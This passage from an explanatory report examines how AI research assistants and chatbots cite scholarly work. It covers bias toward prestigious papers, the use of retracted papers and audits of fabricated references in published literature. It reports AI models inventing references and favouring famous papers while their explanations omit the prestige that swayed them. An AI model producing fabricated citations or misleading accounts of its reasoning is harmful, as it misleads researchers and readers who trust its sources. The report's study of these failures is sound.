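Many flaws are visible only in the body of a paper. For example, the abstract of a teach-back trial might report fewer readmissions, while the results section shows that a third of the patients dropped out. A tool that has only the abstract can report the finding accurately, with a supporting citation, but can't warn the reader about the dropouts.

Research assistants may lack a paper's full text both when they search and when they write. According to Library Learning Space (2025), Elicit, Scite Assistant and Undermind search indexes of titles and abstracts. This makes it hard to find a paper whose relevant finding appears only in its body. When the assistant then writes its answer, it often has only the abstracts of paywalled papers.

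A chatbot that searches the web may not have better access to full papers. When Rao and colleagues tested the links from three chatbots, between 6.6% and 17.0% of the pages blocked the researchers' testing software, and most of these were on academic sites such as ScienceDirect and Oxford University Press. The same sites may block the chatbots' own software, and even an accessible web page for a paywalled paper usually shows only the abstract.

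Paywalls may also affect which papers a chatbot cites. In Naser's audit of models answering from memory, 77% to 92% of the real references were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole, presumably because open-access papers appeared more often in the training data. This does little harm to a reader who wants to open the source, but it leaves out good work in fields that publish mainly behind paywalls.

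The open web also contains much that no scholarly collection would include. In the same test by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, a discussion site, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is more than 15,000 links, though some may not have supported a sentence in an answer. The gap suggests that how often a model links to Reddit depends on how the company sets up its search. Users of ChatGPT's deep research can avoid such links by limiting the search to chosen sites, but they may then miss the news posts and critical comments that reveal a little-publicized retraction.

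### The pull of much-cited papers

Both kinds of tool favour papers that are already well known. The real references in Naser's audit had median citation counts of between 359 and 1,133, depending on the model, while the typical paper in the four fields had 50 to 100. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which reference lists written by models also favoured prestigious journals and conferences. The bias remains when tools search for papers. In the cardiology comparison, the articles from all four AI tools had higher median citation counts than PubMed's. Some assistants favour well-known papers by design. OpenScholar, for example, gives extra weight to a paper's citation count.

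Chatbots might favor much-cited papers because of their prestige or because they are more relevant. To separate the two explanations, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best one. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, journal or conference, and citation count, along with its authors' institutions and citation records. The researchers then swapped everything except the titles and abstracts between prestigious and obscure papers.

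The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each changed between 22% and 27% of theirs, and Llama 3.1 8B changed 63%. Some of these changes may be chance, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. The drop in recommendations for the most prestigious papers is better evidence of bias. These papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their true details, but only 32.5% after the swap. Much of their advantage therefore came from the swapped details.

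Jinadu and colleagues also tried telling the models to disregard prestige. An instruction not to consider fame or citation counts made the three large commercial models slightly more likely to change their choice. A blunter instruction to judge only by the abstract cut the share of changed recommendations across all eight models from 44.2% to 31.4%. It reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more, from 31.6% to 7.6%. An explanation that doesn't mention a famous journal is therefore weak evidence that the journal played no part.

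The models in this experiment chose from a list they were given, as a model does when it picks among papers that software has retrieved. The bias could therefore affect a research assistant as easily as a chatbot. But the experiment covered only computer science and only one recommendation at a time.

There is some evidence that AI search has had the opposite effect on what scientists read. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined what researchers read after Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, and what preprints cited. Both reading and citing shifted towards books and towards newer and less-cited work, although one of the effects on citations was not statistically significant in SSRN, one of the three preprint archives. This does not contradict the other findings, since a tool can favour well-known papers and still show people more unfamiliar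 work than they would have found on their own, and people choose which of its suggestions to cite.

A high citation count is a poor guarantee of soundness. The ten papers Labenbacher and colleagues took from the top of the list of most-cited retracted papers are all famous.

### What a curated corpus can and cannot cure

Makers of research assistants can do more about retraction than about any other fault in the cited work. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that the magazine's journalists asked four tools questions in June 2025 based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus used 18 of the papers, Scholar QA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and it used five when the journalists repeated the test in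 August. The July version of Consensus that Labenbacher and colleagues list may predate this change, so its zero could be out of date. Elicit says it removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted.

Scopus AI and the Web of Science Research Assistant leave retracted papers out of their answers, and Tay recommends this as the default. Labenbacher and colleagues agree for research tools but want general chatbots to show them with a warning, because a historian of the vaccine scare, for example, needs Wakefield's paper.

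No list of retractions is complete. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that a comprehensive database would take more resources than anyone has, because people must check the entries by hand. Publishers use different labels for withdrawn papers, and old copies remain on other websites. *Predicting retracted research* notes that some journals withdraw papers without any announcement. Still, a PubMed search will often show whether a paper has been retracted. Librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, looked up a breast cancer paper retracted on 12 May 2025 and found that both PubMed and the publisher had marked it as retracted (MSK Library, *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*).

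A curated corpus also keeps out Reddit threads. Its maker could license more full text and exclude predatory journals, although HKUST Library's trial suggests that Scite had not excluded them all. These measures would not stop a model from favoring famous papers among those it retrieves, or identify badly designed studies that no journal has retracted.

Models are not yet good at finding the flaws themselves, at least not the three that Thelwall tested. Thelwall gave them the full text of thousands of articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained clear errors in its methods. In every journal, Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles it assessed. OpenAI's GPT OSS did so in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found only two in which the alleged error seemed plausible, and both were too complex to be sure about.

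## Do people check the references?

A link to a passage protects only readers who open it and compare it with the claim. The case for research assistants, and much of the case for chatbots with search, depends on readers doing this.

The earlier tests offer only indirect evidence that many people don't check the references. The experts who compared OpenScholar's answers with human ones seldom mentioned citations, and people in the 2023 test of AI search engines tended to prefer answers with less accurate citations. Neither team set out to count clicks, but the results fit the suspicion that people trust fluent text with links whether or not the links support it.

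People who check their references can still miss invented ones. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, had a chatbot polish a commentary and checked all the references because he knew that chatbots invent them. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned one reference, which turned out not to exist. The chatbot had added it and the checks had missed it, Topaz told the Chinese business reporter 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. A check covers only the current version of the text, so references need to be checked again after each round of AI editing.

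### What it costs to check ten references

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with one reference. Looking up a title takes perhaps half a minute. Reading one of OpenScholar's 250-word passages takes about a minute, and comparing it with the claim might take another. With a bare reference, the reader must also find the relevant part of the paper. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed ten minutes per sentence, but this is only a rough guide to the time required, because they were searching material that a software agent had received rather than journal articles.

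The table applies these times to ten references and to the average number of links that Rao and colleagues found in reports from two deep research agents.

| Task | Ten references | OpenAI's agent, 41 links | Google's agent, 113 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each title | 5 minutes | 21 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Read each linked passage | 20 minutes | 1 hour 22 minutes | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| Find the evidence in each paper | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 hours 50 minutes | 18 hours 50 minutes |

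On these assumptions, a link to the passage saves about four fifths of the work. It saves less when the passage describes a view the paper later rejects, because the reader then has to read the surrounding pages too. The time in the last column is more than two working days, and few people will spend that long on a report they requested to save time.

### What reached print

Authors have more reason to check references than most readers of AI answers do, because their names are on the paper. Three teams have measured the reference errors that authors, reviewers and editors missed.

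Topaz led the best-known audit, which appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the team scanned 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

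The same audit also reports the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which is easy to confuse with the first pair of figures. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts this share at one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. One in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, and the figure of 56.9 is higher because some papers contain several fabricated references. In the worst case that Topaz described, a 2025 paper in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated.

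At the time of the audit, journals had corrected or retracted about 45 of the affected papers, leaving 98.4% with neither a correction nor a retraction. The rate was highest at the end of the period, so many of the papers were only months old, and some journals might have acted since. Others are slow to act. In November 2025, the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper citing a nonexistent *Nature* article, which it credited to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. A year later the journal had not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

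The largest estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). It estimates that these four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The data end in August, so the figure assumes the trend continued to the end of the year.

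In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025, and found 295 with at least one fabricated reference. Only 20 of these papers were from 2024. EMNLP 2025 alone had 154, or 3.7% of its papers.

### Telling an invention from a mistake

People misspelled titles and left out page numbers long before chatbots existed, so each team needed a way to tell fabricated references from ordinary errors.

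Topaz's team kept only the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that carried a PubMed number, which software can look up. A language model then helped separate fabrications from harmless differences such as a shortened title, and independent human reviewers checked the results. Topaz puts the system's accuracy at 91%. If that means 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, several hundred of the 4,046 may be real works.

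Practical Neurology, a magazine for neurologists, notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed. It may have missed many. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the system could catch one only if the reference carried a number that belonged to another paper or to none. Invented papers cited without a number were among the excluded 23%.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were fabricated from the rise in the share they could not match to a real work. They looked for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used a language model to remove items that were not academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real references always remained unmatched, because the software had misread the title or the databases lacked the work. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, which the team attributes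 to language models. If it rose from 1.0% to 1.3%, for example, they would count the extra 0.3% as fabricated without knowing which references those were. The weakness is that any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match would also raise the estimate.

Sakai and colleagues had people decide whether a reference was fabricated. Their software first picked out references that mentioned arXiv or the ACL conferences, compared the titles with several databases, and flagged those without a close match. They then searched for the flagged works by hand and counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find the work, or if the nearest match differed in at least two key details, such as the authors and the page numbers. The second rule will include some badly garbled references to real papers. They stopped at the first fabrication in each paper, so they counted papers with fabricated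 references, not the references themselves.

| Audit | What the team counted | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Fabricated references that carried a PubMed number | 56.9 per 10,000 papers (early 2026) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Unmatched titles above the level before language models | 0.21% of references in bioRxiv to 1.91% in SSRN (August 2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers with at least one reference that failed a search by hand | 3.7% of papers (EMNLP 2025) |

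The rates cannot be compared directly because the studies used different methods, and their estimates for PubMed Central differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references there were fabricated in August 2025. Their sample averaged 51 references per paper, which implies roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, about 24 times the Lancet figure for a few months later. The Lancet study's restriction to PubMed numbers probably explains much of the gap, and Zhao and colleagues' broader method may explain some of the rest. Both teams found the sharpest rise beginning in mid-2024, so the upward trend is much more certain than the rate itself.

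### Did the authors check?

Even the higher estimate is far below the fabrication rates of models that answer from memory. Authors may catch most fabricated references before they submit, or most references may never have come from a chatbot. If chatbots supplied one reference in twenty, invented a fifth of those, and nobody checked, 1% of published references would be fabricated. If they supplied one in a hundred, the figure would be 0.2%, close to what Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central. Nobody knows the share that chatbots supply, so we can't infer from the published rate how careful authors are.

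The evidence is clearer on what happens after submission. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there, even though reviewers, editors and the authors had had another chance to notice them. The estimate depends on distinguishing fabricated references from real works missing from the databases, which nobody had reason to remove. Moderators at arXiv, who do not audit reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references in submissions.

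Among journals in PubMed Central, the most prestigious tenth had markedly lower rates and the least prestigious tenth markedly higher ones, but there was no clear trend with prestige among the rest.

Reviewers miss fabricated references partly because a typical affected paper has very few. Someone who checks five references at random in a paper with one fabrication among fifty has a 10% chance of finding it. In the cancer paper with 18 fabrications among 30 references, someone who checked three at random would find at least one about 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers with a small share of unmatched references, and Sakai and colleagues saw the same pattern in computational linguistics.

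Fabricated references also look familiar. Topaz says they use the names of real, well-known researchers and plausible dates. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented arXiv reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than the people named in comparable real references. A reviewer who recognises the name may well assume the paper exists.

Less experienced authors were more likely to let fabricated references through. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without unmatched references. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27.4%. Larger teams had lower rates of fabricated references, perhaps because more people read the reference list, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

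Topaz's team found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz points out that reviews have longer reference lists, which alone could account for the difference. The higher rate still matters because other researchers and guideline writers use reviews as a shortcut to the literature.

### Which tool was to blame?

None of the three audits identifies the tool behind a fabricated reference. The teams had only the finished papers, where a reference that a chatbot wrote from memory looks the same as one that a research assistant garbled. The Lancet letter lists paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in the arXiv subfields where the writing showed more signs of AI, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. This makes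 language models the likely main cause of the rise, but it doesn't show whether the references came from chatbots like ChatGPT or research assistants like Elicit.

The two teams explain the timing differently. Topaz suggests the rise appeared in mid-2024 because papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. But preprint archives, where papers appear without that wait, showed the rise at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people began using AI search and research agents to collect citations. If so, tools that look things up contributed to the problem, which would count against research assistants and chatbots with search. They offer this only as a possibility, and growing use of ordinary chatbots would also fit the data.

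A fabricated reference does not prove that the author who cited it used AI. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper on attacks against language models, which other papers had cited. An author could have copied the entry from there, or imported it into a reference manager, without using a chatbot.

### PubMed numbers and Copilot

One case is unusual because the authors named the tool. On 29 September 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain by two researchers at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, and it retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026. 李 and 梅 (2026) describe the retraction notice in *谁的锅？* ("Who is to blame?"). The commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot the PubMed numbers of their sources, asked for formatted references, and submitted the result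 without checking it. Most of the dozen or more references did not appear in any public database. The authors had also used AI to generate a figure, which broke the journal's rules.

The authors apparently did not need Copilot to find any papers. They already had the PubMed numbers, each of which leads to exactly one record, so a reference manager could have retrieved the details without generating any text. The fabrication happened during a clerical step, where an author would least expect it. Pasting a few of the numbers into PubMed would have revealed the mismatch within minutes.

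In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high school student who had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified them. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review.

### Automated checks

Software can look up every reference in a manuscript, which a reviewer rarely has time to do. Topaz's team recommends that journals run this check before peer review, screen papers they have already published, and record fabricated references as a separate category in research-integrity databases.

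Several publishers were already checking references by the time of the Lancet letter. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the health news site STAT that they used automated tools for this and had found no fabricated references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they also had tools to verify citations, while PLOS was still looking for a suitable one.

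In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, described how the journal checks references. Software screens each submission for references that it cannot verify in existing databases, and editors look further into anything suspicious. The journal rejects a paper with inappropriate fabricated references, even after initially accepting it, and may contact the authors' institution if the problem is widespread. Kleinert said that current tools cannot reliably recognise the most realistic fabrications.

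One reason to expect such misses is that databases can list publications that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. Their own method accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently, so it would also accept a fabrication that enough people had copied.

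False alarms are a bigger practical problem. The software that Sakai and colleagues used flagged 2,950 papers, but their search by hand confirmed a fabrication in only 295. Papers with one flagged reference contained a fabrication about 5% of the time, compared with 77% for papers with four or more. A conference that automatically rejected papers over one unmatched title would therefore nearly always be wrong. Sakai and colleagues propose adding a check to the program that ACL authors already use to test their formatting, to warn them before they submit.

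Editors and researchers disagree about what should follow a confirmed fabrication. Howard Bauchner of Boston University, writing in the same issue of *The Lancet*, calls it misconduct and wants journals to retract the paper. Sakai and colleagues would usually ask for a correction, since the error may have come from a database. Cohen and Yagel (2026) report in *Did you cite your sources?* that the preprint server arXiv bans authors for one year if their submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, arXiv takes their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.
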